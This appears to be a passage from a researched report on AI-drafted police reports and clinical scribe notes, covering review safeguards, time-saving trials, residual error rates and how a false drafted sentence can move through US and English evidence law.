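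The team tested two safeguards: actively looking for errors in the report and watching the body-camera footage. The article calls these "largely effective". *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, the team's conference poster from May 2026, calls the protection "partial". Both descriptions can be true, since a safeguard may remove most of the harm and still leave some.

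The participants had only read about the incident, whereas an officer would have been there. The researchers had also told them to look for errors, and an officer who has found nothing wrong in the last 50 drafts may check less carefully. Still, this is the most direct evidence that telling people specifically to search for errors, or having them watch the footage, can reduce the damage a false AI report does.

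Checking a draft against footage may not catch its errors either. Discover Magazine describes an experiment in which a falsified police report misled volunteers even though the video did not support it. Those who identified more with the police relied more on the report. Someone who reads the draft first may see in the video what the draft led them to expect, so watching the footage first is probably better.

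Adams would change the order of work instead. In his "middle-to-middle" process, the officer begins with an outline, rough notes or spoken words, the software turns these into prose, and the officer edits every sentence. The officer has to commit to an account before seeing the machine's, which gives them something to compare it with. *For the record* offers some support from medicine, where approval of notes was highest when clinicians drafted them with AI. But approved notes aren't necessarily accurate, and an officer's first notes can be wrong too.

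Training might also help people catch errors. Quinn pointed out that before officers use a breathalyser or a radar gun, they go through tedious exercises and learn what can make the readings wrong. Raka and colleagues want trainee doctors to practise on simulated consultations with planted errors that become harder to spot. The trainees would also estimate how many errors they had caught, then learn the true number. This would address misplaced confidence, which planting an obvious error such as a flying squirrel in a draft does not. When the team looked at 25 leading American medical schools in May 2026, none of the AI curricula they identified explicitly covered AI scribes.

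### Departments that switch the checks off

Several of Draft One's checks are optional. In Colorado, police in Arvada and Westminster disabled the nonsense sentences, while Frederick and Wheat Ridge used them, according to Westword (2025). Leaving them off seems to be more common. According to a report quoted by Techdirt, Axon's chief executive said in a video that most agencies were choosing not to enable the feature.

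Police agencies had switched off tools that indicate which reports AI had written, according to government documents that Mother Jones obtained and its reporter Tekendra Parmar described in Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025). Many departments trying Draft One did not disclose its use, which could leave both prosecutors and defence lawyers unaware of it.

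The tools in those documents are AI-use notices, which are meant for later readers who may need to check the report against the footage. Nonsense sentences are used earlier, to test whether the officer is checking the draft before it is submitted. Frederick used the nonsense sentences but had turned off the automatic notice, according to emails that EFF obtained. Switching off a notice therefore doesn't prove that officers stopped checking their drafts, but it removes a prompt for anyone else to check the reports.

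Responding to EFF's investigation in July 2025, an Axon spokesperson told Ars Technica (*Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*) that the company is open about how Draft One is used and that its protections include "mandatory human decision-making at crucial points". That fairly describes the sign-off, which the product's design prevents officers from skipping. But it doesn't show how many errors officers find, and Axon leaves some of the stricter checks to its customers.

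Police departments stress the officer's responsibility. Sergeant Bob Younger of the Fort Collins, Colorado, police told Westword that officers assess and edit nuances such as sarcasm and the interpretation of statements before they submit a report. An officer in Meriden, Connecticut, argued that the tool pushes officers to read their reports thoroughly, according to Criminal Legal News. This is possible, since people can also grow careless about their own writing, and filling in a draft's blanks requires some attention.

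Departments may also have good reasons to disable the nonsense sentences. They irritate careful officers, and a missed one, such as a reference to a flying squirrel, could embarrass the department if it reached a court file. But a department that disables them without replacing them has only the officer's word that the report was checked. It could instead have a supervisor compare a few random reports with the footage every month, as Boulder planned to do. That would take more work than a software setting, but it would also test for plausible falsehoods and omissions.

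### How many errors remain

Even a careful signer will leave some errors, and in a large department they add up. The number of unsupported statements that remain after review is

reports × unsupported statements per report × (1 − share caught).

Suppose a department files 1,000 reports whose first drafts contain an average of 0.4 unsupported statements each, the average for a 40-statement report at the illustrative 1% risk per statement used earlier. That makes 400 unsupported statements in total. If officers catch 80% of them, 80 remain. If the errors are independent, those 80 would be spread over about 77 reports, or one in 13.

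The 80% catch rate is an assumption. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught about a third of the faulty drafts, and at that rate 267 of the 400 statements would remain. The table shows how the number remaining changes with the quality of the software and of the checking.

| Unsupported statements per first draft | Share caught | Remaining in 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | One third | 267 |
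| 0.4 | 80% | 80 |
| 0.4 | 95% | 20 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 40 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80 |

The errors that remain after review are also more plausible, on average, than the original ones. Suppose 40 of the 400 unsupported statements are absurd and 360 are plausible. If officers catch all 40 absurd statements and 280 of the plausible ones, they have caught 80% overall, but the 80 they missed are all plausible, and those are the errors most likely to convince a prosecutor.

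A supervisor who caught half of the 80 errors that got past the officer would leave 40. Catching half is optimistic, because the supervisor wasn't at the scene and reads the same fluent text without the footage, and the remaining errors are mostly ones that look right on the page. The calculation also excludes omissions, which signers probably catch less often.

Better software would help, but less than its error rate suggests if people check its drafts less carefully. The last row of the table shows a tool that makes half as many errors, but whose users catch 60% of them instead of 80%. The department would still file 80 unsupported statements, the same number as with the worse tool.

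## Do the tools still save time when the draft is checked?

How carefully people check a draft depends partly on what the checking costs them. The time a drafting tool saves on each record is

writing time avoided − time spent checking and correcting.

Suppose an officer needs 25 minutes to write a narrative alone, and the software supplies a draft almost at once. If the officer skims the draft for three minutes, the software saves 22 minutes. If the officer spends ten minutes reading it closely and correcting it, the saving falls to 15. If the officer also replays a 30-minute recording, the report takes 15 minutes longer than writing it alone. An agency that bought the tool to save time therefore has a reason to limit checking.

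### The Manchester trial

The strongest test of police software found no time saving. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, where Barter is a police lieutenant. After training in May 2024, 42 officers used Draft One, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and 43 wrote reports as usual. The team preregistered the trial, fixing its hypothesis and methods before collecting data.

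The study's times came from the department's records system, which logs when an officer opens a new report and when the officer sends it for review. Officers had to open the report before requesting a draft, so the recorded time included producing, reading and correcting the draft. It also included filling in forms and any interruptions.

The officers submitted 755 reports. The ranges below are calculated from the published standard errors. A minus sign means reports took less time with AI.

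| Reports included | Average without AI | Difference with AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 minutes | −30 minutes | −107 to +48 |
| All but the longest 5% | 47 minutes | +3 minutes | −4 to +10 |
| Under four hours | 51 minutes | +2 minutes | −6 to +10 |
| Under one hour | 30 minutes | +0.4 minutes | −3 to +4 |

The first row is the preregistered result. Its range includes both a large saving and a large loss, so on its own it is little help. A few reports stayed open for many hours, probably while officers did other things, and these outweigh the rest. Dropping the long reports makes the estimate much more precise, but could hide a saving if the software had turned some long reports into short ones.

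The most useful analysis kept every report and used the logarithm of its duration, which reduces the influence of extreme cases. The estimated effect ranged from about 20% less time to 20% more. For a typical 43-minute report, the largest saving in that range is about nine minutes. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect.

The team suggests that officers already used templates for common incidents, and that much of the work is outside the narrative, such as entering each witness and piece of property. This data entry could explain why a large percentage saving on the narrative becomes a small one on the whole report, but if the software saved 20 minutes on the narrative, the whole report should still have taken about 20 minutes less.

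Another reason, Barter said in Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, was that officers spent time verifying and correcting the drafts. According to an account quoted by Techdirt, they removed irrelevant material, fixed inaccuracies and added facts the software had missed, and Barter said it was "just easier to type the report themselves". This is plausible, but the trial recorded only the total time, so we can't tell how much of it officers spent checking.

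Axon's Noah Spitzer-Williams objected in KSL's *AI revolution* that the study had not been peer reviewed and ignored officers' anecdotal feedback. The *Journal of Experimental Criminology* has since published the study, and the researchers also asked the officers for their views.

### Why it felt faster

In that follow-up survey, *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025), 48% of the officers who had used Draft One said it saved them time. Adams told RTI International that he saw confirmation bias, because officers badly need a tool that saves time and a vendor has told them that this one will. Officers who had kept writing reports as usual did not differ significantly from the users in how much they thought the tool improved speed, which supports him. Expectation may have shaped these opinions as much as experience did.

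Barter's explanation is that the tool leaves officers with "a lot less thinking to do", which feels like saving time.

Adams went further on the podcast and said the officers who felt faster were empirically wrong. The trial doesn't quite establish that, because it compared the averages of two groups, and some officers may have saved time while others lost it.

### Hertfordshire and Anchorage

A British evaluation suggests that correcting a draft can take up some or all of the time saved. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) covers version 1 of ADA, a tool that Hertfordshire Constabulary used to draft witness statements from video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. An officer with dyslexia reported "huge" time savings. Officers who already wrote well tended to save less because they spent longer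 correcting the drafts, and one said that editing a disjointed statement took longer than writing it from scratch.

Critics usually cite the evaluation for a different result, an increase of 18.5 minutes per incident, which Adams reports in a passage quoted by the ACLU. That number is a projection from very few cases. Calls that led to an investigation lasted six minutes longer with ADA and needed 48 more minutes of administration. Calls that involved no crime lasted two minutes longer and needed 12 more minutes of administration. The 18.5 minutes appears to be an average of the total increases for the two types of call, weighted for the roughly 11% of calls that need a witness statement.

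Walley and Glasspoole-Bird themselves called the evidence on productivity inconclusive. Officers were still helping to develop the tool, and the calls may have been longer because they were questioning witnesses more carefully.

The interviews and sample statements are better evidence of the trade-off. ADA produced a draft in two or three minutes, but officers then had to look for errors that were easy to miss. One error in the project's log was a claim that the weather had been clear and nothing had blocked the witness's view, though the witness had said neither. In another draft, a man took the phone from his partner's hand and disconnected her emergency call, while in the officer's version he knocked it out of her hand. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird asked whether an officer under time pressure would check such a detail. They also warned that a short-staffed department might expect officers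 to generate statements quickly and move on to the next call.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, decided against Draft One after a free three-month trial that ended in late November 2024. Deputy Chief Gina Burington had hoped it would save officers significant time, but reviewing the drafts cut into the time they saved on writing, according to *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* (Early, 2024). Officers also had to add things they had seen but not said aloud. Burington left open trying again as the technology improves. The department later adopted a different AI tool to search investigative data such as jail calls, according to KTOO's *Anchorage police adopt AI to analyze investigative data*.

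### Departments that report large savings

Other departments say that Draft One saves them a lot of time. Axon's original figure, an 82% time saving, came from the police in Fort Collins, Colorado, and Adams told Proof News that it was based on officers' own accounts of how much time they had saved. By April 2025, Axon (2025) was quoting 67% from the same department.

Sergeant Keel of Heber City estimated that AI tools saved him six to eight hours a week. This is one person's estimate of his own time, and Particle.news' *Utah Police Press On With AI Report Trials After 'Frog' Gaffe* reports that a draft from a staged traffic stop still needed substantial editing. In Pima County, Arizona, a deputy showed Fox News how Draft One could produce in five minutes a report that he said would have taken him 30. He knew people were watching, and the demonstration didn't measure how long an officer takes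 to verify a confusing report at the end of a shift.

Mindy Casto, the police chief in Fresno, California, estimated a saving of 20% but said the department had no scientific way to calculate it, according to Police1. Individual officers there said they saved as much as 20 or 30 minutes per report, but KVPR (2024) noted that they chose when to use the tool and had so far used it only in misdemeanour cases. If officers choose the software for reports that suit it, they may honestly report large savings that would not carry over to the rest of their work.

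The sheriff's office in Leon County makes the most specific claim. In a 90-day trial, reports took an average of 24.6 minutes by hand and 9.46 minutes with Draft One, a reduction of 61%. Measured times are better evidence than a general impression, but selection could explain part of this gap too. Manchester avoided that problem by assigning officers at random.

When Proof News asked Axon about the independent research, the company said that its figures reflected the experience of many agencies and that Draft One had saved officers 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year. That is 22 minutes per report, more than twice the largest saving that fits the Manchester analysis of all reports. Some departments may save more time than Manchester, and the software has presumably improved since 2024. But any total of minutes saved depends on an estimate of how long officers would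 have taken without the tool, which people seem to misjudge.

### Small savings in clinics

AI scribes seem to save clinicians some time. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026), the largest comparison, followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe between 2023 and 2025. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the health record overall, a reduction of about 3%. For a doctor who sees 20 patients in that time, the overall saving is 40 seconds per patient.

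Work outside scheduled hours did not fall significantly, although vendors promise doctors that they will work less in the evenings. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the time they saved on other tasks, which could include checking notes for accuracy. Most adopters had chosen to use the scribe, so the result may not apply to clinicians who are less willing to use it.

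A comparison group matters when effects are this small. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a review, describes a group of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users cut their time in notes from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit, while non-users in the same setting went from 5.0 to 4.7. The scribe users' time fell by 30 seconds per visit, but that was only 12 seconds more than the drop among non-users.

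Studies that time only the writing tend to report larger savings. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reported that a scribe cut documentation time by 69.1% in simulated consultations, but the consultations as a whole, including review and editing, were not significantly shorter. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, an Australian study, estimated a saving of 35% to 41% by applying assumed reading and typing speeds to the notes. That method accounts for the time spent reading a draft but can't estimate the time needed to check whether it is true.

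Randomised trials have found clearer benefits for workload than for time. The trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, assigned 238 doctors to Microsoft's DAX, Nabla or no scribe. Only one of the two products reduced documentation time, by 9.5%. Both significantly lowered doctors' ratings of their task load, and work exhaustion also fell, according to *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review. Another randomised trial found a reduction in time spent in the health record, but not in after-hours work once the researchers excluded outliers.

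The evidence on burnout is promising but less certain. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* covered 263 clinicians in six American health systems. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, though such a quick change could partly reflect enthusiasm for a new tool. The 2026 review pooled the available studies, and its predicted range for the result of a future study still included no benefit.

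### How much checking fits into the time

The more time officers save, the less they can have spent checking the draft against the footage. If Leon County's average of 9.46 minutes covers the whole job, it includes requesting the draft, filling its blanks, reading it and correcting it. Officers could have replayed the footage for a disputed sentence or two, but few could have watched a long encounter from start to finish. The same limit applies to any department that saves most of its writing time.

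One direct measurement of editing in clinics comes from *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed notes from a Swedish healthcare provider that used versions 1.0 and 1.1 of Tandem's scribe. The median time between a clinician's first and last edit was 93 seconds, and it hardly changed as clinicians gained experience. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a clinician could read a 370-word note once in that time. Clinicians could not replay the consultation, because the system does not store the audio.

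The 93 seconds is only a rough estimate of checking time. It leaves out any reading before the first edit or after the last, and it includes time when the clinician was doing something else. It also excludes 138,196 notes, more than a third of the total, that had no recorded edits. Clinicians may have accepted those notes unchanged, corrected them later in the health record or discarded them. Sanmark and colleagues, some of whom work for Tandem, could not tell which.

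A lack of time savings is much weaker evidence of careful checking. Manchester's officers may have studied every sentence, or they may have spent their time on data entry and on making the prose sound like their own. Biro and colleagues' experiment with doctors also showed that the time a person spends on a draft doesn't indicate how many errors they found.

The workload results suggest that these tools could be worth using even if they save no time overall. An agency could let officers or clinicians use the time saved on drafting to check the draft against the recording, and staff might still be less exhausted. But the studies measured that relief under ordinary working conditions, where people chose how much to check, and part of it may have come from not having to think so hard about the record.

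## How does a drafted record become evidence?

A false detail that remains in a record after sign-off can affect a case long before anyone applies the rules of evidence to it. At a US criminal trial, the rule against hearsay often keeps the police report itself from the jury. But that rule mostly doesn't apply earlier, when officials decide whether to hold someone, what charges to bring and what plea deal to offer, and they can rely on the report alone.

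### One sentence, from the roadside to the jury

In the hypothetical traffic stop, the report said, "The driver admitted drinking and stated that he had a couple of beers at a game," but the passenger had been talking about himself. Suppose the driver then refuses a breath test and loses his balance in the roadside exercises because of an old knee injury. The officer arrests him for drunk driving, a misdemeanour, and signs the report. The department has lifted Axon's default limit on using the software for arrest reports.

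| Stage | Who relies on the sentence | Standard | Is anyone likely to check the recording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Nobody, since the report doesn't exist yet | Probable cause | No |
| Review of the arrest | A judge | Probable cause | Very unlikely |
| Charge | A prosecutor | Probable cause at least, though many offices want enough evidence to convict | Sometimes |
| Bail | A judge | Whether he will return to court, and whether he is dangerous | Very unlikely |
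| Plea offer | Both lawyers, then a judge | Usually some factual basis for the plea | Mainly if the driver objects |
| Trial | A jury or judge | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Likely if the sentence is in dispute |

The last column is an estimate based on each reader's time and motives, because nobody appears to have measured how often people make the comparison.

Probable cause means roughly a fair probability that the person committed a crime. It depends on what the officer knew at the time, so a report written an hour later can't make a bad arrest lawful. But the report is usually the main evidence of what the officer knew. Stanley warns that the software could pick up background speech the officer never heard and add it to the report, where it could make an unlawful search look justified. The Oklahoma City sergeant's draft shows how such speech can get in, because it included a remark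 he didn't remember hearing about the colour of a car.

If the police keep the driver in custody, a judge must normally review the arrest within 48 hours, under *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975) and *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991). The judge can decide from the officer's sworn statement, without hearing from the driver or a lawyer. An officer can copy the disputed sentence from the report into that statement. The judge might have found probable cause from the smell of beer and the poor balance alone, but the admission makes the decision easy.

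A false sentence in a warrant application is hard to challenge. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the defence must show that the officer lied or showed reckless disregard for the truth, and that the application would have failed without the false part. A defence lawyer could argue that signing an AI draft without checking it is reckless. But many courts look for signs that the officer seriously doubted the statement. An officer who trusts the software has no such doubts, so automation bias could help the warrant survive.

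The prosecutor may decide on the charge after reading the file for a few minutes. Most misdemeanours don't go before a grand jury, and even a federal grand jury can indict on hearsay. Federal Rule of Evidence 1101 exempts grand juries, warrants, preliminary hearings, bail and sentencing from most of the evidence rules, and many states have similar exemptions.

The error is most likely to come out at the plea stage, because that is when the driver first reads the sentence, or hears it from his lawyer, and knows he never said it. If he objects, his lawyer can quickly find that moment in the footage, which may show which man was speaking. But a defendant who was confused, frightened or drunk may assume the report is right. Others may accept a deal because fighting the case would cost them more in lost wages than the fine.

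The sentence can also harm the driver outside the criminal case. Many states decide whether to suspend a driver's licence in a separate administrative hearing, where the officer's sworn report can be used as evidence. The driver could lose his licence even if the prosecutor later drops the charge.

### How the sentence reaches a jury

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. The disputed sentence contains two such statements. The first is the driver's supposed remark about the beers, which the prosecution can use because the rules allow a party's own words as evidence against them. The second is the officer's written claim that the driver made the remark. The prosecution normally needs the officer to testify before it can use that claim.

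Prosecutors often can't use either of the two hearsay exceptions that seem to cover a police report. Federal Rule 803(8) allows public records, but in criminal cases it excludes matters that law enforcement personnel observed, at least when the prosecution offers them. Rule 803(6) allows records that an organisation makes in its regular business, but many courts don't let prosecutors use it to avoid the limit on public records. The drafters were wary of police reports because officers write them with a prosecution in mind.

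The officer can still bring the sentence into the courtroom in several ways:

- **From memory.** The officer testifies, "He told me he'd had a couple of beers." A witness must have personal knowledge, but an officer who sincerely and wrongly remembers the remark will usually pass that test.
- **After refreshing their memory.** If the officer forgets, the prosecutor can show them the report, take it back and ask again. The jury hears the answer, not the report. The officer may also have reread the report before coming to court.
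- **By reading the report aloud.** If the officer still can't remember well enough, Rule 803(5), on recorded recollection, may let the jury hear the relevant passage. The officer must once have known the facts and must have made or adopted the record while they were fresh.

Rule 803(5) covers a record the officer "adopted", so the officer needn't have written the sentence the AI drafted. The rule also requires that the officer once knew the facts, which should exclude a false admission, but the judge largely has to rely on the officer's word that they knew them.

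An amendment to Rule 801, which a U.S. Supreme Court order (2026) set to take effect on 1 December 2026, opens another route in federal courts. It allows a testifying witness's earlier inconsistent statement to count as evidence of the facts even if the witness did not make it under oath at a proceeding or deposition. Under the previous rule, the jury could use such a statement only to judge the witness's credibility.

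Suppose the officer watches the footage before trial and testifies that the passenger mentioned the beers. Under the amended rule, a federal prosecutor could offer the signed report as evidence that the driver mentioned them. Few prosecutors would want to after seeing the footage, but they could also use the rule for details that no footage can settle. The defence can use it too, if the report is more favourable than the officer's testimony. Most drunk-driving cases are in state courts, which have their own rules. Twenty-two state jurisdictions already had rules broader than the old federal one, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025). Pennsylvania, for instance, accepts an earlier inconsistent statement that the witness signed and adopted in writing.

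### Confronting the officer, and the software

The Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors can't use an absent witness's "testimonial" statement unless the witness is unavailable and the defence has had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. A police report written for a prosecution is normally testimonial. If the officer leaves the force and doesn't testify, prosecutors generally can't use the report instead.

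The right doesn't clearly extend to software. Rule 801 defines a statement as something a person asserts, so a language model's output isn't a statement until someone adopts it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, reasons that hearsay law fits AI poorly because nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

A defence lawyer might compare the signing officer to the expert in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), where the Supreme Court held that prosecutors couldn't use one forensic expert to present another analyst's testimonial statements. The argument is unlikely to succeed, though the comparison is appealing if the officer remembers nothing beyond the draft. The absent witness in *Smith* was a human analyst, whereas the officer was at the traffic stop and has vouched for the text.

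### What the prosecution must hand over

Prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused and could have changed the result. This duty comes from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), and later cases extended it to material that undermines a witness and to information held by the police. Body-camera footage of the driver saying "Not me" would qualify if the words were audible.

A first draft could also qualify. If it attributed the beers to the passenger and the officer changed this to the driver, the defence would want to know why. If the first draft already contained the false admission, it would help show that the sentence came from the software, not the officer's memory. Stanley asks whether *Brady* covers these drafts, though a duty to disclose them is of little use if nobody keeps them.

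Another federal law, the Jencks Act, requires prosecutors to hand over a witness's earlier statements once the witness has testified. It covers written statements that the witness made and "signed or otherwise adopted or approved". An officer's final report clearly meets that definition, but an unedited AI draft may not, because the officer hadn't yet approved it.

In *Generative Suspicion*, Resch advises defence lawyers to ask for the drafts and other material, including the model version, its instructions, the officer's inputs and any accuracy surveys. Axon asks officers in its own survey to flag "False Statements" and "Incorrect Timelines", so their answers could be useful. But the prosecution may not have everything on the list. According to Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI-Generated Police Reports* (2025), the algorithms belong to the vendor and even the police can't inspect them. A lawyer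 might need to subpoena the company for the algorithms, and it would probably object that they are trade secrets.

A defendant could also plead guilty before learning that software wrote the sentence at issue in the police report. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that, before a guilty plea, the Constitution doesn't require prosecutors to disclose material that only undermines a witness. Some states require more disclosure.

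Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* argues that a lawyer who doesn't know AI was used in an investigation can't properly challenge probable cause or the credibility of the officer who swore to it.

### Clinical notes face fewer obstacles

Courts admit clinical notes more readily than police reports because doctors write them to treat patients. A hospital can usually get a note admitted as a business record with a certificate from whoever keeps its records, so the doctor doesn't have to testify. The other side can object that the circumstances make the note untrustworthy, but it has to show why.

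Rule 803(4) separately allows statements that people make for medical diagnosis or treatment, such as an account of symptoms and how they began, because patients have a strong motive to tell their doctors the truth. That motive does not make a statement reliable if an AI scribe invented it or attributed the words of someone else in the room to the patient.

A single wrong line could matter in several kinds of case:

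- **Injury.** A crash victim says his neck still hurts, but the note reads "denies neck pain". The insurer's lawyer presents this as the victim's own admission.
- **Custody.** A mother describes her former partner's daily drinking, and the note attributes it to her. Medical privilege might keep the note out, but states differ on when a custody dispute overrides it.
- **Disability.** In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed officials to deny disability benefits on the basis of written medical reports, even though they were hearsay. If a note says that a claimant climbs flights of stairs when she said steps, it could cost her the benefit.
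- **Malpractice.** The note is often the main evidence of what the doctor asked, found and advised. A normal examination supports the doctor's defence, until someone notices that the consultation was by telephone. Then a harmless-looking invention makes the doctor seem dishonest.

Civil courts generally decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, so one line in a record can decide a close case. Patients can testify that they never said what the note records, but a judge may doubt them because they are seeking money. If the scribe's vendor has deleted the audio, nobody can settle the dispute by listening to it. The driver in the traffic stop is better off in this respect.

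### In England, an agreed statement can replace the witness

Written statements carry more weight at trial in England and Wales. Under section 9 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967, the prosecution can read out a witness's signed statement without the witness coming to court if it includes a declaration of truth and the defence doesn't object in time. Errors like those in Hertfordshire's AI-drafted witness statements are therefore more dangerous if the defence overlooks them. However, the English disclosure code requires investigators to keep draft witness statements whose content differs from the final version.

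### Does drafting change the basis of suspicion?

Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, has made the most developed legal case against AI-drafted police reports. He calls the problem "generative suspicion". In a March 2025 review for Jotwell, the law professor Mary Fan described his concern that details the AI predicts from typical reports could hide a lack of probable cause. A draft can also blur the order of events, which often decides whether a search or arrest was lawful. If an officer searched a car and then smelled cannabis, a draft that reversed the two could make an illegal search look legal.

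He also worries about unusual cases. Resch recounts his example of a tourist arrested at Yellowstone National Park for handling a bison calf. A model trained mostly on urban police reports might leave out facts needed to establish the wildlife offence.

Fan herself raised the objection that police reports were formulaic long before AI. Officers reused old text and changed little more than names and dates. Ferguson accepts that much report writing already involves filling in blanks. Draft One also leaves some blanks for the officer's legal justification, so the software doesn't supply all the reasons for an arrest.

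Ferguson's argument is still partly right, because AI makes formulaic text harder to recognise. A judge who reads the same sentence about bloodshot eyes in 30 reports may start to doubt it, but a language model can phrase that detail differently each time and mix it with real facts from the stop. The legal test for an arrest stays the same, but it becomes harder for judges to tell whether the officer met it.

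He also argues that paperwork restrains the police. An officer who faces an hour of writing has a reason to let a minor offender go, and a faster tool weakens that reason. This effect may be small, since the Manchester trial found no time saving, but it could be larger if departments save as much time as Leon County reported. A researcher could test this by comparing arrests for minor offences before and after departments adopt the software, ideally with a staggered rollout.

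Stanley adds that having to write down the reasons for a stop or search reminds officers of the legal limits on their power. That seems plausible, but it is hard to know how well the reminder works when an officer pastes in an old paragraph.

### Can the draft overwrite the officer's memory?

The ACLU's main evidentiary argument is that officers should give their own account before they see or read anything based on the recording. Stanley points out that the footage and the officer's memory are separate sources of evidence. If the officer starts with an AI summary of the footage, the court may get an account that repeats the footage instead of a second source.

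A simple calculation shows the danger. Suppose a transcript attributes an admission to the driver 95% of the time when he made one and 5% of the time when he didn't. If a judge starts with even odds, a transcript containing an admission raises the probability of a real one to 95%. Suppose also that an officer's unaided memory would attribute an admission to the driver 90% of the time when he made one and 20% when he didn't. If the two sources are independent and both report an admission, the odds that he made one are (95 ÷ 5) × (90 ÷ 20), or about 86 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%.

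But if the officer's memory came from the draft, the memory adds no evidence, and the probability is still 95%. A judge who treats the memory and the draft as independent thinks the chance of error is just over 1% when it is 5%. These figures are illustrative, but the mistake is the same with other numbers.

The experiment by Spearing and colleagues suggests that a false draft can change memory, though its participants had only read about the incident.

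Before AI drafting, police departments debated whether officers should watch their footage before writing reports. Officers who watched it first could adjust their memories to match. Reading an AI draft first is riskier than watching the footage, because the draft can be wrong about things the recording captured correctly. For example, the footage might show two men in a car, while the draft attributes the passenger's words to the driver.

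As an alternative, Stanley suggests that officers could record a spoken account of what happened, and software could transcribe it and tidy it up. The department would keep the recording. Draft One's option to work from an officer's narration is close to this if the officer speaks before reading a draft or watching the footage, and the department keeps the audio.

### "The officer signed it"

Defenders of drafting tools respond that the officer adopts the report by signing it, can be cross-examined about every word, and usually has a recording that either side can play. Many handwritten reports had no recording to check them against.

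At trial, cross-examination can reveal that an officer signed a draft without checking it carefully. Resch recommends asking the officer how long they compared the draft with the footage, what discrepancies they found and which sentences they changed. An officer who can't answer will lose credibility. But if the officer sincerely remembers the false admission, the jury may only see a confident witness who checked the report quickly. Most defendants plead guilty, so in most cases nobody asks the officer these questions.

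The recording is the better safeguard, particularly for words that the defendant disputes, but it helps only if someone has a reason to play it. The driver has one, but he wouldn't notice a false detail about what the officer saw before stopping the car. The recording can also be unclear at the point in dispute, since the noise that caused the software's error may also keep a jury from making out the words. If the lorry drowned out "Not me", the footage could show that the passenger mentioned the beers without proving that the driver denied drinking.

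US evidence law does not presume that a signed report is unreliable because AI helped draft it. Resch therefore goes too far in saying that lawyers should treat every AI-assisted narrative as unreliable until someone traces each fact to its source, though this is sensible advice for a defence lawyer preparing a case.

### Would proposed Rule 707 help?

Rule 707, a proposed federal rule on AI evidence, would rarely affect drafted reports. The Advisory Committee wrote it to close a gap in Rule 702, which requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. A party might avoid those requirements by presenting a program's output through someone who only ran the program. Under Rule 707, the output would have to meet the same standards.

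The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish proposed Rule 707, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The department argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence. Other critics thought the new rule was so broad that it could cover routine material such as location data, or that it would favour litigants who could afford technical experts. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that the problem was already real, especially in criminal cases. Some argued that the rule would encourage the use of AI evidence without experts, but Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

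In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft but didn't send it out for further comment. The new version applies to "artificial intelligence" rather than everything "machine-generated", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. The committee planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) describes the committee's 15 October meeting in Boston, which opened with a panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that, as of May, Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect even if the project continues.

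Rule 707, as revised in the draft, would almost certainly not apply to a sentence in an AI-drafted police report saying that a driver admitted drinking. The draft covers AI output only if Rule 702, the rule on expert testimony, would apply to a witness who said the same thing. An officer who testifies that a driver admitted drinking is an ordinary witness describing what they heard. The officer's signature on the report makes Rule 707 even less likely to apply, because the prosecution would present the sentence as the officer's own account.

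Other output from the same software might count as expert testimony. If a prosecutor offered a program's analysis of which man's voice was on the recording, without calling an expert, it would resemble such testimony. An automatic translation of a suspect's words might also count, since courts require human interpreters to be suitably qualified. An AI-suggested diagnosis is closer to expert opinion than an account of symptoms is, but once the doctor signs the note, a hospital can present the diagnosis as the doctor's own.

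The draft's explanatory note tells judges to look at what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce its output. Even without the rule, defence lawyers could ask the same questions about a drafting tool now. But even if the committee extended Rule 707 to signed reports, the rule's title would still limit it to evidence "Presented at Trial". By the time of trial, the disputed sentence would already have influenced the charge, the bail decision and the plea offer.

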